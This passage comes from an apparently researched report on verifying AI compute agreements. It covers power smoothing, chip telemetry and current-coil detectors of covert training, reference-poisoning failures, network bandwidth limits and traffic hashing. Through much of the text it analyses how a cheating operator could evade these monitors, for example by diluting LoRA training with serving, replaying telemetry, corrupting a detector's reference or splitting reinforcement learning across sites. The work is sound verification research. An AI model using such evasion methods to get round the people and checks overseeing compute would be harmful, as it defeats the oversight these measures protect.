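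Choukse and colleagues tested or simulated several ways of smoothing these power swings. Filler calculations during the pauses slowed the real job by less than 5%, but they waste energy and take up processor time. Nvidia's GB200 chips have a setting that stops power from falling below a chosen floor. In a simulation with the floor at 90% of the chip's maximum, energy use rose by 10.5%. Energy storage in the rack avoids that waste but needs extra hardware. Choukse and colleagues recommend combining storage with smoothing on the chip.

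Power smoothing is spreading. Nvidia promotes the GB200 setting to data-centre customers, and the prototype in *EasyRider* spreads an 80% drop in a rack's power over tens of seconds. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes software that the company has used on real training jobs. Oracle says that the built-in feature wears out after one to two years, depending on use, and is not a long-term solution. But Choukse and colleagues, some of whom work for Nvidia, called its expected life reasonable compared with a chip's typical five years of service.

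A flat load is therefore about as likely at an honest site as at a dishonest one, but a strong swing every few seconds at a site declared as serving-only would be hard to explain by customer traffic. It could still come from permitted small runs or other heavy computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists climate simulation, molecular modelling and financial modelling as work that power readings alone cannot distinguish from training. In April 2026 it found no published study of how often power-based detection raises false alarms.

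Smoothing also leaves some variation in power. With the GB200 setting alone, a chip's power can still vary by at least 20% of its maximum, which would be 20 megawatts in a 100-megawatt job but under 3 megawatts in a run the size of Beam's. Slow changes, such as the start and end of a run and its breakdowns, are harder to absorb than fast ones because storing enough energy to cover them takes a great deal of equipment. Beam's pretraining typically needed about an hour to recover from a breakdown, which is long enough for a 15-minute meter to register.

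A 14-megawatt dip in power would be easier to notice at a smaller site. It is about 8% of the estimated power of the Horinger campus and about 1.5% of that of Colossus 2. At a site that also serves customers, a scheduler like those many operators already use might give the idle chips other work within minutes, which would shrink or eliminate the dip.

### Sites that are already busy

A conversion need not raise a site's power draw, because the chips may already have been just as busy serving customers. In the simulations by Vercellino and colleagues, the serving site drew at most 80% of its rated power and the training site 73%, so on those numbers a conversion would lower demand slightly. In the POLCA measurements, however, training peaked at about 97% of the limit and serving at 79%. Whether demand rises or falls depends on the model, the software and the chips.

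The change in power demand would be small either way. If a run took 8% of the chips at a full site, demand would fall by about 0.6% of the site's rated power on the first pair of figures, or rise by at most 1.4% on the second. By comparison, demand at the simulated serving site at 60% utilisation typically varied by 15% of rated power over the year. A run would be even harder to detect at a site that mixes serving and training. DeepSeek already moves machines from serving to training at night, which fills the night-time dip in demand that an observer might otherwise watch.

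An outsider would have the best chance of detecting a conversion at a site that went from running well below capacity to running at full capacity. The simulated serving site averaged 0.39 megawatts at 40% utilisation and could reach 0.80, so its demand would roughly double. But commercial sites also double their computing capacity for ordinary reasons. Epoch AI's estimate of Horinger's capacity rose from 41,000 to 81,000 H100-equivalents between May and August 2026 because Huawei had opened another building.

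## Power and activity measured at the chip

Power measured from outside the site is a single total for thousands of chips, so converting 8% of them to a covert training run can be hidden by normal variation in the power the rest use. An inspector with access to the building can measure chips individually, and whether a particular chip is training a model then matters more than whether the site's total power use is unusual.

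An inspector can collect the chip's telemetry through NVML, a standard Nvidia library. This costs nothing, but the readings pass through software that the operator controls. Alternatively, the inspector can bring a sensor, such as a coil that clamps around the cable feeding the chip and picks up changes in the current. The operator cannot rewrite the coil's readings, but somebody has to install and guard a coil at each chip.

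### Why training looks different at the chip

Training includes a backward pass, which serving lacks and which takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass. A chip therefore needs about three times as much computing, and roughly three times as much energy, to train on a piece of text as to read it. It must also keep the forward pass's intermediate results in memory until the backward pass has used them, so memory load and power draw change together in a pattern that repeats with every training step.

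The easiest part of training to recognise is the update, a step absent from serving, in which the chip changes the model's weights. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the current that a single Nvidia H200 drew and found a brief, deep dip at each update. They think the chip spends most of the update waiting for its memory, so it does less arithmetic and draws less power.

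How hard a chip is working is a much poorer sign of training. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100 and compared each one's ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic with that of training. About a third (101) fell within the training range. Reading a long prompt, which is ordinary customer work, had almost the same ratio as training. Detectors therefore have to look at how the readings change over time.

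### Readings from the chip's own sensors

In June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari published the kind of false alarm rate that had been missing in April. Rahman works at MIRI, whose draft agreement would depend on this kind of detection, and Tajdari works at the University of Virginia.

The researchers read nine signals once a second: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, the clock speeds of the processor and the memory, and how much data passes in each direction between the chip and its host computer. None of these exposes the model's weights or its training data. They collected 1,404 runs, about 117 chip-hours, on nine Nvidia models ranging from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and scientific simulation.

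Researchers cut power readings from nine chip models into short windows and calculated 166 statistics for each window, including how much the power varied and how regularly the variation repeated. They then fitted a random forest, a program in which several hundred decision trees vote on the answer. With 30-second windows, the forest was right 98.2% of the time on runs it had not seen. It recognised 98.9% of the training and flagged 3.06% of other work as training. Five-second windows worked almost as well. When the researchers fitted the forest to eight of the chip models and tested it on undisguised work on the ninth, it was right more than 99% of the time. Inspectors could therefore prepare a detector on their own chips and use it on models they had never tested.

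Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds trying to evade their own detector, inventing 20 families of disguise and refitting the detector after each round. Once it had been fitted on examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time. Its performance against a disguise left out of the fitting is a better guide to a real inspection, since a cheating state would presumably try something new.

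| What the disguise does | Caught by a detector fitted only to undisguised work | Caught by a refitted detector that had no examples of this disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the chip look less busy | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| Cuts memory use or imitates other software | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| Mixes training with serving | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| Combines several methods on one chip | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| Spreads the job over several chips | 72–100% | 99.6–100% |
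| Exploits knowledge of the detector | 6–100% (detector from the previous round) | 43–87% |

The 43% is for LoRA (low-rank adaptation) mixed with a lot of serving. LoRA trains a small add-on to a model and leaves the original weights unchanged, so each update is short. Disguised training of the full model by an evader with the same knowledge was caught 87% of the time. Training on several chips was the easiest to catch because the chips have to exchange results, which affects every chip's readings.

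Some disguises also raised power use elsewhere in the computer, which the chip's own readings don't capture. For 49 workloads, Rahman and Tajdari compared those readings with measurements from a smart plug on the desktop computer that housed the chip. The rest of the computer drew about 70 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180 to 230 watts under several of the disguises, because managing them put a heavy load on its main processor.

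These are good results, but they come from machines with at most eight chips, far fewer than in a run like Beam's. Rahman and Tajdari expect larger runs to be at least as distinctive because of all the communication. That seems likely to me for honest runs, but nobody has tested it.

The mix of work is a bigger problem for the false alarm rate. The tests did not include serving many users at once, which is most of what a commercial data centre does, so the 3.06% could be higher or lower there. They also left out chips from Huawei, Google and AMD, as well as reinforcement learning, during which most of the chips may only be generating attempts at problems. A detector that correctly labelled those chips as running inference would miss that they were part of a training run.

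Rahman and Tajdari also assume that nobody has tampered with the readings. An operator with full control of the software could invent readings or, while the chip trained, replay ones recorded during honest work. Rahman and Tajdari call for sensor readings that the operator's software cannot alter, a hardware signature on each reading to prevent substitution or replay, and a check that the monitoring program is genuine. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), the tamper-resistant hardware and trusted monitoring software that this requires do not exist yet.

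Timing measurements may be a partial substitute when neither the chip nor its host computer can be trusted. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) found that calculations and memory accesses take longer when a chip is also doing something else, and that the delays followed patterns that revealed how heavily it was in use. These delays could expose a busy chip that the operator had reported as idle, but the tests have to run on the suspect's hardware.

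### A coil on the supply cable

The coil avoids the tampering problem. Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings of the current to one H200 while it ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their detector distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on language models it was not trained on. They sampled the current about ten million times a second, but nearly all the useful information was below 20,000 cycles a second, and accuracy barely fell when they discarded most of the samples. A much cheaper instrument might therefore be enough.

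They then recorded four disguises and tested whether a detector given examples of three could catch the fourth. It caught every disguise but one at least 99% of the time. The exception was again LoRA diluted with serving, which it caught 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the language model. Adding a separate test for the dip in power at each update raised that to at least 98%.

On the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp measured the slowdown, disguised training processed 28% to 69% less text per second than ordinary full training. At those rates, Beam's 22-day pretraining would have taken between 30 and 71 days. This estimate is rough because the slowdowns were measured while adapting small models on a single chip.

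All of these detectors need examples of training, and preferably of disguised training too. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead used an approach that Scher and Thiergart had proposed, which is to record what the chip is supposed to be doing and flag anything else, so that the inspector doesn't have to guess how the operator might cheat.

The experiment used a coil on an H200 and a small language model with 168 million weights. The declared work was reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. Kimpson fitted a one-class model, which learns from examples of only one category, to recordings of this work. The model scores each five-second window by how much it differs from the declared work. Separate recordings of declared work set the threshold above which a window counts as suspicious.

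This model flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways, although none of the examples it learned from contained training. Kimpson then ran it as a continuous monitor that raised an alarm when three of five successive windows were suspicious. The test day contained 188 usable episodes of hidden training during declared serving, each lasting between five seconds and four minutes. Kimpson counted all 188 as caught, including 47 in which an alarm was already on when the episode began. The median delay was 3.0 seconds.

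The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours. There were no alarms in the remaining time, when the chip was serving, but less than half an hour of testing cannot rule out a rate of about six false alarms an hour. The scores for honest and hidden work also overlapped slightly. Declared windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while training and non-AI work scored between 0.66 and 0.71.

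An alarm from this monitor indicates undeclared work, not necessarily training. The alarm was on 99.8% of the time when the chip ran undeclared non-AI work. It also went off for a training run that threw away every update and so produced no model. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but doesn't prove a violation. The method would suit a site that declares a fixed list of models to serve. A cloud company whose customers can run anything would have to declare everything they run, and Kimpson did not test how the reference recordings would grow with such a list.

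Training can also serve as the reference. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, fitted a one-class model to the power readings of a chip training models from Meta's Llama family. Training of Qwen, a Chinese family of models, was close to that reference. Inference and the training of an image classifier were much further away, and the training of BERT, an older kind of language model, fell near the boundary. The test used one chip in a controlled setting. The approach would raise fewer alarms about harmless non-AI work, but to evade it an operator would only have to make training look different from normal training, whereas under Kimpson's method hidden training has to look like the particular work the operator declared.

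### How a bad reference fails

Kimpson's method depends on a reference that the inspector has to record on the operator's chips. Some mistakes in the reference would be obvious to the inspector. When Kimpson left idle time out altogether, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time on the test day.

Other mistakes, such as letting training into the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, give no visible sign. Kimpson set the threshold so that 5% of the windows in those recordings scored above it. If training makes up 5% of the windows, the threshold rises to the level of the training scores, and hidden training goes undetected. Adding just 18 windows of training, or 90 seconds, to 340 windows of honest work reduced detection of the best-hidden run, in which training and serving shared the chip continuously, to zero. A higher threshold also means fewer alarms on honest work, so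 the monitor appears to the inspector to be working unusually well.

The other part of the reference is the examples that define normal work, and including training among them has a similar effect. When training made up 7% of those examples, the monitor missed an ordinary full training run completely.

A monitor's alarm threshold can end up too high without any cheating. In one test, Kimpson left idle time out of the examples of normal work but kept it in the recordings used to set the threshold. The idle windows scored high, which raised the threshold, and the monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes while producing no false alarms.

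A monitor can be tested by running a known training job and checking whether it raises an alarm. This test exposed the idle-time mistake but not the 90 seconds of training, because the monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training even though it missed better-hidden training. The test job has to resemble the declared work as closely as the hidden job would. Kimpson also recommends spreading the recordings over several days. A monitor using a reference made from about four minutes of serving on one day flagged 29% of the serving on other days.

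Inspectors would also have to make sure that the operator was not training during the recording. They could not rely on the recording for this, because its purpose is to help them recognize training later. They could watch the software being loaded, or cut the chip off from everything except the declared job, but either would be more intrusive than clamping a coil around a cable. Nuclear arms control has a similar problem. One way to verify a warhead is to compare its radiation with that of a template warhead, and the hard part is showing that the template is authentic.

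### How much computing a power reading can rule out

If an agreement allows small training runs, as the MIRI draft does, the inspector needs to know roughly how much computing took place as well as whether it was training. Energy use could indicate the amount, since every operation uses some. Rahman and Tajdari argue that an operator can move the energy use around or do less training, but cannot disguise training by making it use as little energy as serving the same amount of text. The argument holds if the inspector knows how much text the chip has processed, but a power meter doesn't measure that, so the figure has to come from the operator.

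Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much an operator could gain from this, assuming that the inspector had a perfect power meter and that the declared work ran in the number format the operator stated. Even so, the energy used per operation varies. On an Nvidia A100 it ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Most of the difference came from the number format, but the values being multiplied also changed the energy almost twofold. Within the 16-bit format they took as the declared one, the range was 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules.

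A cheating operator could do the declared work at the cheap end of that range, leave the inspector to allow for the expensive end, and spend the difference on hidden work. If *D* is the number of declared operations, the energy budget limits the hidden operations to

hidden operations ≤ [(*r*<sub>high</sub> − *r*<sub>low</sub>) × *D* + *S*] ÷ *r*<sub>hidden</sub>

Here *r*<sub>high</sub> and *r*<sub>low</sub> are the most and least energy a declared operation can use, *r*<sub>hidden</sub> is the least energy a hidden operation can use, and *S* is the uncertainty about the energy the chip uses for everything else. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free. More declared work therefore lets the operator hide more energy use but leaves less time for the hidden work.

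The worst case for the inspector is a chip whose declared work fills 42% of its capacity. The other 58% of the time is free, and hidden work in an 8-bit format can run at twice the speed of the declared format, so the chip could do up to 1.16 times its normal full capacity in secret. That figure assumes that everything goes the cheater's way at once. When Kimpson and colleagues actually built such a schedule, with the same energy use as an honest one, it hid 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The true limit lies somewhere between 0.41 and 1.16, and neither is much use for enforcing a cap. It falls as the inspector learns more:

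| What the inspector knows or can assume (each row adds to the one above) | Most that could be hidden, as a share of the chip's capacity |
|---|---|
| Power use and the format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from running it again on trusted chips | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much per operation as the language-model layers that the team measured | 0.071 |
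| The chip is warm and has work loaded throughout | 0.059 |

The second row holds only if the inspector can check the chip's clock speed. Energy per operation depends on the chip's voltage, which changes with clock speed, and a power meter shows neither. Without that check, running the work again gains almost nothing and the limit stays at about 1. Kimpson and colleagues say that no method of checking clock speed is ready to use, although an antenna beside the rack might eventually work. If the inspector could assume that the hidden work used 16-bit numbers, as serious training probably would, that alone would cut the first figure from 1.16 to 0.66.

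The team measured A100s with the chip's own energy counter and did not extend the 0.059 limit to a whole facility. If the limit applied across a fleet, it would leave about the same gap as the 6% error that Dean and Larsen expect even from strong audits, so a very large company could still hide a run of Beam's size. Energy accounting would be more useful at a site with 20,000 chips, where 6% would be about 1,200 of them.

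### An operator who knows the detector

Rahman and Tajdari conclude that defenders are "structurally favored". An operator can't train without updating the weights, nearly every disguise failed once the detector had examples of it, and jobs spread over several chips were the hardest to hide. In their last round, the evader could study the detector. They call this a "disaster scenario for governance", like a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing its software.

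Under a treaty between rivals, however, the operator would have a copy of the detector from the first day and would not need to steal it. Neither China nor the United States is likely to let the other install a secret program or sealed sensor in its data centres, and a state accused of cheating would want to see how the detector reached its answer. Both sides would therefore insist on inspecting it. On this view, the last round is the normal case, and the 98.2% applies to an opponent that treaty inspectors would rarely face.

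The objection is right about who would have the detector, but that would not necessarily make the detector useless. A lot depends on whether the disguise or the detector is updated last. The existing detector caught the best disguise in the final round only 6% of the time, not much more than the 3.06% rate at which it flagged honest work. If the treaty froze the detector, an operator could try disguises in private until one got through. After refitting on similar disguises, the detector caught 43% to 87% of those it had not seen. If those rates hold from window to window, a chip flagged 43% of the time would stand out from an honest one within minutes.

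An agreement could therefore publish the detection method but let inspectors keep updating it and run each new version on stored readings. An operator's disguise would then have to fool every new version for as long as the readings were kept. Inspectors could also keep secret which chips they would measure and when, since at least one of the final-round disguises relied on knowing how the detector divided up time. Rahman and Tajdari leave open whether repeated rounds would make the detector harder to fool in general or whether an evader with a copy of it could always evade it.

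Disclosing how the monitor works may weaken Kimpson's method less, because that knowledge doesn't make training look like a particular declared job. But Kimpson did not test an operator who adapted the disguises to the monitor, and an operator who knows the method also knows to corrupt the reference.

Rahman and Tajdari's four multi-chip disguises all came from the round before the evader saw the detector. Their 99.6% result is therefore weak evidence of how the detector would perform against a large job run by someone who has studied it, which is the most important case to test. The worst single-chip result may overstate the danger because LoRA limits what training can change, as Gargiulo and Kulp point out. It would be a poor way to build a much better model from scratch, and is more of a threat to a rule like MIRI's limit on modifying existing models.

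Disguising a training run also takes more computing. Even against a power meter on the whole facility, the most effective disguise that Kimpson and colleagues simulated needed 93% to 267% more computing to train small models to the same standard. That might deter a company, but a government that wanted the model badly enough could accept the extra computing. Unless the government also converted more chips, its run would take about two to four times as long, giving inspectors more time to find it.

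## Network changes inside and between data centres

Rahman and Tajdari found training easiest to recognise when several chips shared the job, because those chips had to keep exchanging results. In a run like Beam's, thousands of chips exchange results over cables and switches that an inspector can count. A converted site needs a network that can carry this traffic, so an observer could look for the traffic or for work to prepare the network for it.

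### How the chips are joined

AI chips have their fastest connections inside the rack. In an Nvidia GB200 rack, copper links let 72 chips send one another about 65 terabytes a second in total, and software can treat them almost as one large processor. The back-end network connects racks across a hall. Each chip normally has its own connection to this network, often of 400 gigabits a second, which lets a GB200 rack send about 3.6 terabytes a second to other racks. A separate front-end network carries customers' requests, stored files and all other traffic into or out of the building. It can carry very roughly one terabyte a second per rack.

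Links out of the site are slower still. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives 100 gigabits a second as a typical speed for one link at a data centre's edge, and a large site has many such links.

Training needs the back-end network to combine corrections to the model's weights. In the simplest way of dividing the job, every rack holds a full copy of the model and reads different text. At each step, every rack produces one correction per weight, and the racks have to combine their corrections before the next step can begin. Beam has 501 billion weights, so at two bytes per correction a full set is about one terabyte, and each rack would have to send at least that much roughly every three seconds. Real runs divide the work in more complicated ways, so these figures are only a guide to the scale.

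A serving rack sends text to its customers. A token takes up about four bytes, but Cankaya and colleagues note that streaming services often wrap each token separately, which adds about 200 bytes. If a rack writes 20,000 tokens a second across all its customers, it sends about 12 megabytes in three seconds. The training rack sends about 80,000 times as much in the same time.

| Route | Approximate speed in one direction | Time to move one terabyte |
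|---|---|---|
| Between chips inside a GB200 rack, all links together | 65 terabytes a second | 0.015 seconds |
| From a rack into the back-end network | 3.6 terabytes a second | 0.3 seconds |
| From a rack into the front-end network | 1 terabyte a second | 1 second |
| Out of the site on one 100-gigabit link | 12.5 gigabytes a second | 80 seconds |

Inside the hall, the contrast can be much weaker. While a model answers, it keeps a working memory of the conversation. Many services read the prompt on one group of machines and write the answer on another, so they have to pass that memory across. For Meta's Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights, it comes to about 330 kilobytes per token, or over three gigabytes for a prompt of 10,000 tokens. A rack that passed on the memory for one such prompt every second would send nearby racks about 800 times as much data as it sent to customers. That is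 still only a hundredth of the training rack's traffic, but an observer measuring the load on the back-end network would need a baseline for that particular service.

### Preparing the network

If the racks at a serving site had only low-bandwidth links between them, the operator would have to lay cable before training. A full-speed network for the 6,144 chips that pretrained Beam needs one cable from each chip to a switch and about as many again between the switches, or more than 12,000 in all. Suppliers' records would show the purchase of the parts. Technicians would have to install them in a working hall, where an inspector with a plan of the original cabling would see the difference.

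Operators that already use the same machines for training and inference, as DeepSeek and Beam's developers do, could start a covert training run without recabling. Their cables were in place before anyone signed an agreement, so an inspector who checked them would find nothing new.

The remaining changes are in software. Cloud companies use rules in the switches to divide one physical network into partitions, so that one customer's machines cannot reach another's. To assemble a large training cluster, an administrator would merge partitions so that machines that used to serve different customers could communicate. Nobody outside the building could see this change, but the switches' configuration records would show it unless someone altered them, and the request that led to it might show it too.

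An inspector would need to read records as well as look at cables. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors from the United States and China get broad physical access to frontier AI companies and read-only access to their internal communications, worklogs, code repositories and chip readings. Someone with that access could ask why two customers' network partitions had been merged. The company keeps these records and could falsify them, but a false story would have to be consistent across all of them.

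A covert run also needs training data. At four bytes each, Beam's 23.8 trillion tokens would fill about 95 terabytes, which a single 100-gigabit-per-second link could carry in about two hours. That volume would not stand out, since a site with 100 of the serving racks in the example would send out about 35 terabytes a day. The direction of the traffic might be more revealing. Cankaya and colleagues assume that a site serving text sends out at least roughly as much as it takes in, because each token is sent wrapped in extra data. A large one-way transfer into such a site would look odd, but a site whose customers upload video takes in large amounts anyway, and a company that already trains models may have the data on its own disks. The site's internet carrier would see the volume of traffic but not its contents, because operators encrypt it.

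Splitting a run between sites takes much more capacity. To move one terabyte every three seconds, an operator would need about 27 dedicated links of 100 gigabits a second. The carrier leasing the fibre would know about the links. However, large cloud companies already have such connections for copying data between regions, so a new lease would mainly stand out at a smaller operator. Sites need far less capacity if they train separately and synchronise only rarely, although Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest successful decentralised run at only about 0.1% of frontier scale.

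### Limiting the links between racks

Observers would learn more from the network if an agreement first required it to be unsuitable for training. Adding new cable would then be a violation, whatever the operator meant to do with it.

Removing the back-end network from sites that only serve models might do little by itself to prevent covert training. On the figures in the table, the front-end network could carry a terabyte of corrections in about a second, which is slow for a three-second training step but workable. An agreement would have to limit the front-end network too.

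In 2024, Scher and Thiergart proposed that inspectors allow fast links within groups of, for example, 128 chips, but restrict each group's outside connection so that it could carry text but not the weight updates used in training. They thought this would need only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need to enter the building and monitor the equipment, but they would not need to see the operator's code.

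If the limit were 10 megabytes a second for each rack, the serving rack in the example would stay under it, since it sends about 4 megabytes a second. A terabyte would take about 28 hours to send, so a training step that used to take three seconds would take more than a day.

MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments on real AI chips showing that bandwidth limits affect training and inference differently enough to tell them apart. Separately, the engineering firm Amodo built a prototype that limits the traffic of each tray of servers, using the programmable processors that manage a server's network connection. Anyone who can reprogram those processors can presumably lift the limit, so inspectors would have to guard them as closely as the cables.

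The limit would burden honest operators in several ways. They would have to process each prompt and generate its answer in the same rack. Loading a new model through the restricted link would take a day, so inspectors would need a separate route for approved models. Images and video are the hardest problem. A minute of compressed high-definition video is nearly 40 megabytes, as much data as 200,000 streamed tokens, and a limit loose enough for a video service would let through far more training traffic.

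### Recording what crosses the network

A limit controls only how much data passes. A network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable, can also provide evidence of what the data was. Because the traffic contains customers' messages and trade secrets, most designs give the inspector only a hash of it. A hash is a short code calculated from the data that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal its contents.

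*If you can't trust, then verify* describes the basic procedure. One computer calculates a hash of every output file and can do nothing else. A second computer, in a secure room, reruns the calculations behind a small sample of the files. It releases only a signed message confirming that an exchange complied with the treaty and that the inputs reproduced the recorded output.

Rerunning calculations on a second computer in a secure room can separate training from serving without anyone outside the room reading the operator's code. To reproduce an answer, the second computer needs the prompt and a declared model with fixed weights. Even a million-token prompt is only about four megabytes. To reproduce a training step, it would need the state of the run at that moment, which for Beam was 7.7 terabytes, or about two million times as much. An agreement could therefore require every output to be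 reproducible from a declared model and a small input, and no ordinary training step could pass. The same calculation can give slightly different results when repeated, so operators would have to make their software repeatable or record enough detail for an exact rerun.

Cankaya and colleagues designed a device for the first half of this procedure. It would sit where a data centre connects to the outside world, at a point where traffic is unencrypted, and hash everything that enters or leaves. They want it to work at sites with 100,000 chips or more. An operator could still try to hide data in places that a hash of the contents does not cover, such as the timing of packets (the small units in which networks send data) or unused header fields. The device would therefore rewrite those fields and control when each packet is sent.

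The other difficulty is that each side would suspect a chip supplied by the other. Cankaya and colleagues propose using passive optical splitters, simple glass components that send part of a light signal down a second fibre. The operator can monitor the line to the inspector and check that it carries only the expected hashes. Where the device needs random numbers, the two sides generate them together so that neither can choose them. So far this is a design on paper, and the researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

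The operator has to keep the traffic itself for as long as the agreement requires, in case the inspector asks about it. For the site with 100 serving racks, that would be about 13 petabytes (13,000 terabytes) of outgoing traffic a year. The inspector does not need to check much of it. If a fraction *p* of the records are false and the inspector checks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

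1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

With 3,200 checks, an inspector would have a 96% chance of catching an operator who falsified one record in a thousand.

The formula gives the same answer at a site of any size, but a stolen or forbidden model has a fixed size. A one-terabyte model hidden in a month of that site's outgoing traffic would make up about a thousandth of it, and 3,200 checks would probably find it. Spread over a year, the model would make up less than a ten-thousandth of the traffic, and the same number of checks would find it only about a fifth of the time. The inspector could have the same chance of finding it as before by making 3,200 checks every month, and a year's delay would be a considerable setback for the cheater. But at a site ten times larger, the inspector would need ten times as many checks.

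The device that Cankaya and colleagues describe covers only the data centre's outside link. They say it prevents the results of covert work from being taken out but does not directly prevent the work itself. They leave taps on the internal network to later research. They assume the building is guarded against hidden transmitters, and they do not address how to rerun the work or decide what is legal.

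A tap on traffic entering and leaving the site could miss a forbidden training run until after it had finished. It could expose the operator only when the new model or its answers left the site, since no declared model would reproduce those answers. That might deter a cheat, but it gives almost no warning. A tap on the back-end network would record the corrections that chips exchange during training, and so could expose a run within days.

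*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a wider scheme of this kind, in which taps inside the data centre would record enough to show which hardware did each piece of work and when. The draft aims for a cost below 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. A hash that fails to match could mean cheating, a fault in the checking software or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. Inspectors could not treat every mismatch as a violation without the agreement soon collapsing, but excusing them all would leave cheaters with little to fear. The draft proposes testing the system beforehand to learn which errors are common, and agreeing on a series of steps that require increasing disclosure and end in a finding of either error or malice, though nobody has yet worked out those steps.

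Mathematical proofs might eventually replace the secure room. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) described a system that lets a company commit to a model and then prove that a response came from it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify agreements on pacing. They would show whether the declared work was genuine, but inspectors would still need taps or some other method to show that the chips had done nothing else.

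### Reinforcement learning looks like serving

All these measures work best against pretraining. Reinforcement learning is harder to catch because most of its chips, about 80% in Beam's case, generate attempts at problems, and that text passes easily through a link designed for serving.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* concludes from this that the current prototypes would probably be ineffective. An operator could write attempts on 95% of its chips at the monitored sites and calculate the weight updates on the other 5% in a secret data centre. Inspectors at the monitored sites would see racks producing text within the permitted limits.

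Beam's figures show how small the secret site could be. Its reinforcement learning used about 10,500 chips. If these were the same type as in pretraining, 5% of them would equal about 1,200 H100s. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether intelligence services could find a site of about that size. The 20% that Beam's developers used would equal about 4,800 H100s, still below the 10,000 H100s at which an agency would probably find the site.

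The scheme's weak point is that the new weights have to return to the racks that write the attempts. Under a limit of 10 megabytes a second, a complete set of Beam's weights would take more than a day to reach each rack. An operator could shorten the wait by sending only a small update, though this would somewhat limit what the model can learn. Sampling would be a better defence than the limit here, because attempts written by an updated model would not match those of any declared model. Inspectors could also erase a rack's memory at intervals and let it reload only approved models, but in Amodo's first test, provably erasing a rack and its storage drives took about a day.

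Sampling outputs would not catch an operator who used the unchanged declared model to write attempts at tasks and trained a different model on them elsewhere, because every output would match the declared model. This would be less efficient, since the model writing the attempts would no longer be improving, but network traffic would look normal. To detect it, an inspector would have to find out who the text was for.

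Dean and Larsen propose that companies log what their computing is used for. Companies would record attempts generated for reinforcement learning as internal inference, separate from work for customers, and count them as capabilities research when they help to build a stronger model. They would also have to mark any customer traffic later used for training, which accounts for 2% of the company's computing in one hypothetical breakdown. Because those answers went to real customers over an ordinary connection, no network measurement could have identified them as training data. An auditor would have to rely on the company's own account of how it used them, and would need some way to check it.

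### The dispute over inference-only verification

Much of the research has gone into proving that chips only serve models, because serving is much easier to describe than legal training. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, published on 1 December, warns against putting all or most of the field's technical and political effort into this approach. Inference-only verification aims to show that the monitored chips run only permitted models, which suits a worldwide pause on training. Lui contrasts it with training verification, which would check that training stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of operations. She considers training verification more technically demanding, but it would let some training continue.

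Inference-only checks would not be enough to enforce the caps that governments might accept. The draft by Scher and colleagues would still allow smaller training runs, and in Dean and Larsen's example of a company after a slowdown, serving customers takes only about half of the computing. Even if the checks worked perfectly on that half, a cheating operator could use the rest for a covert training run. Inspectors could try to keep inference and training in separate buildings, with the fast network only in the one where training is legal, but they would still need a way to check what happened there.

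The case for starting with inference is mostly about order. As Lui notes, the AI 2040 plan recommends inference-only checks first and verified training later. Governments could pause training, keep existing services running and use the time to develop the harder checks. They could also test finished models before allowing them into service, which does not require anyone to have monitored the training. Lui says that inference-only verification is not useless and that researchers should keep working on it, and she does not argue for going straight to training verification. The disagreement is about how much to rely on this one approach. Relying on it heavily looks risky because it assumes that governments will choose a complete pause and that somebody will close the gap that reinforcement learning leaves.

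Neither approach is ready. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, the LessWrong blogger David (in Somerville) (2026), like IFP, expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and he thinks the new tools would allow them to be turned back on. AI Frontiers argues that governments need not wait for these tools, because inspectors inside the companies could use existing monitoring systems. Inspectors would have an advantage over any tap on the outside link, because they could find a merged partition or a change in a switch's settings before the run began, provided they knew which of the day's many changes to ask about.

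## Capacity withdrawn from cloud and AI customers

An administrator who merges two network partitions is putting their chips to a new use. At a busy site, those chips were probably already answering customers' requests or being rented to customers. Customers pay for this capacity and tend to complain when they get less of it. If the operator takes the chips from them, they could be the first people outside the company to notice a conversion.

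### Where the chips would come from

At any moment, every chip that an operator controls is in one of four uses, so its total capacity *C* is

*C* = *S* + *L* + *R* + *I*

Here *S* is the capacity the operator uses to serve its own AI customers, *L* is the capacity it rents to others, *R* is the capacity it uses for its own research, and *I* is idle capacity. A covert run has to draw on one or more of these, or on new chips that raise *C*. Customers lose capacity only if the run draws on *S* or *L*.

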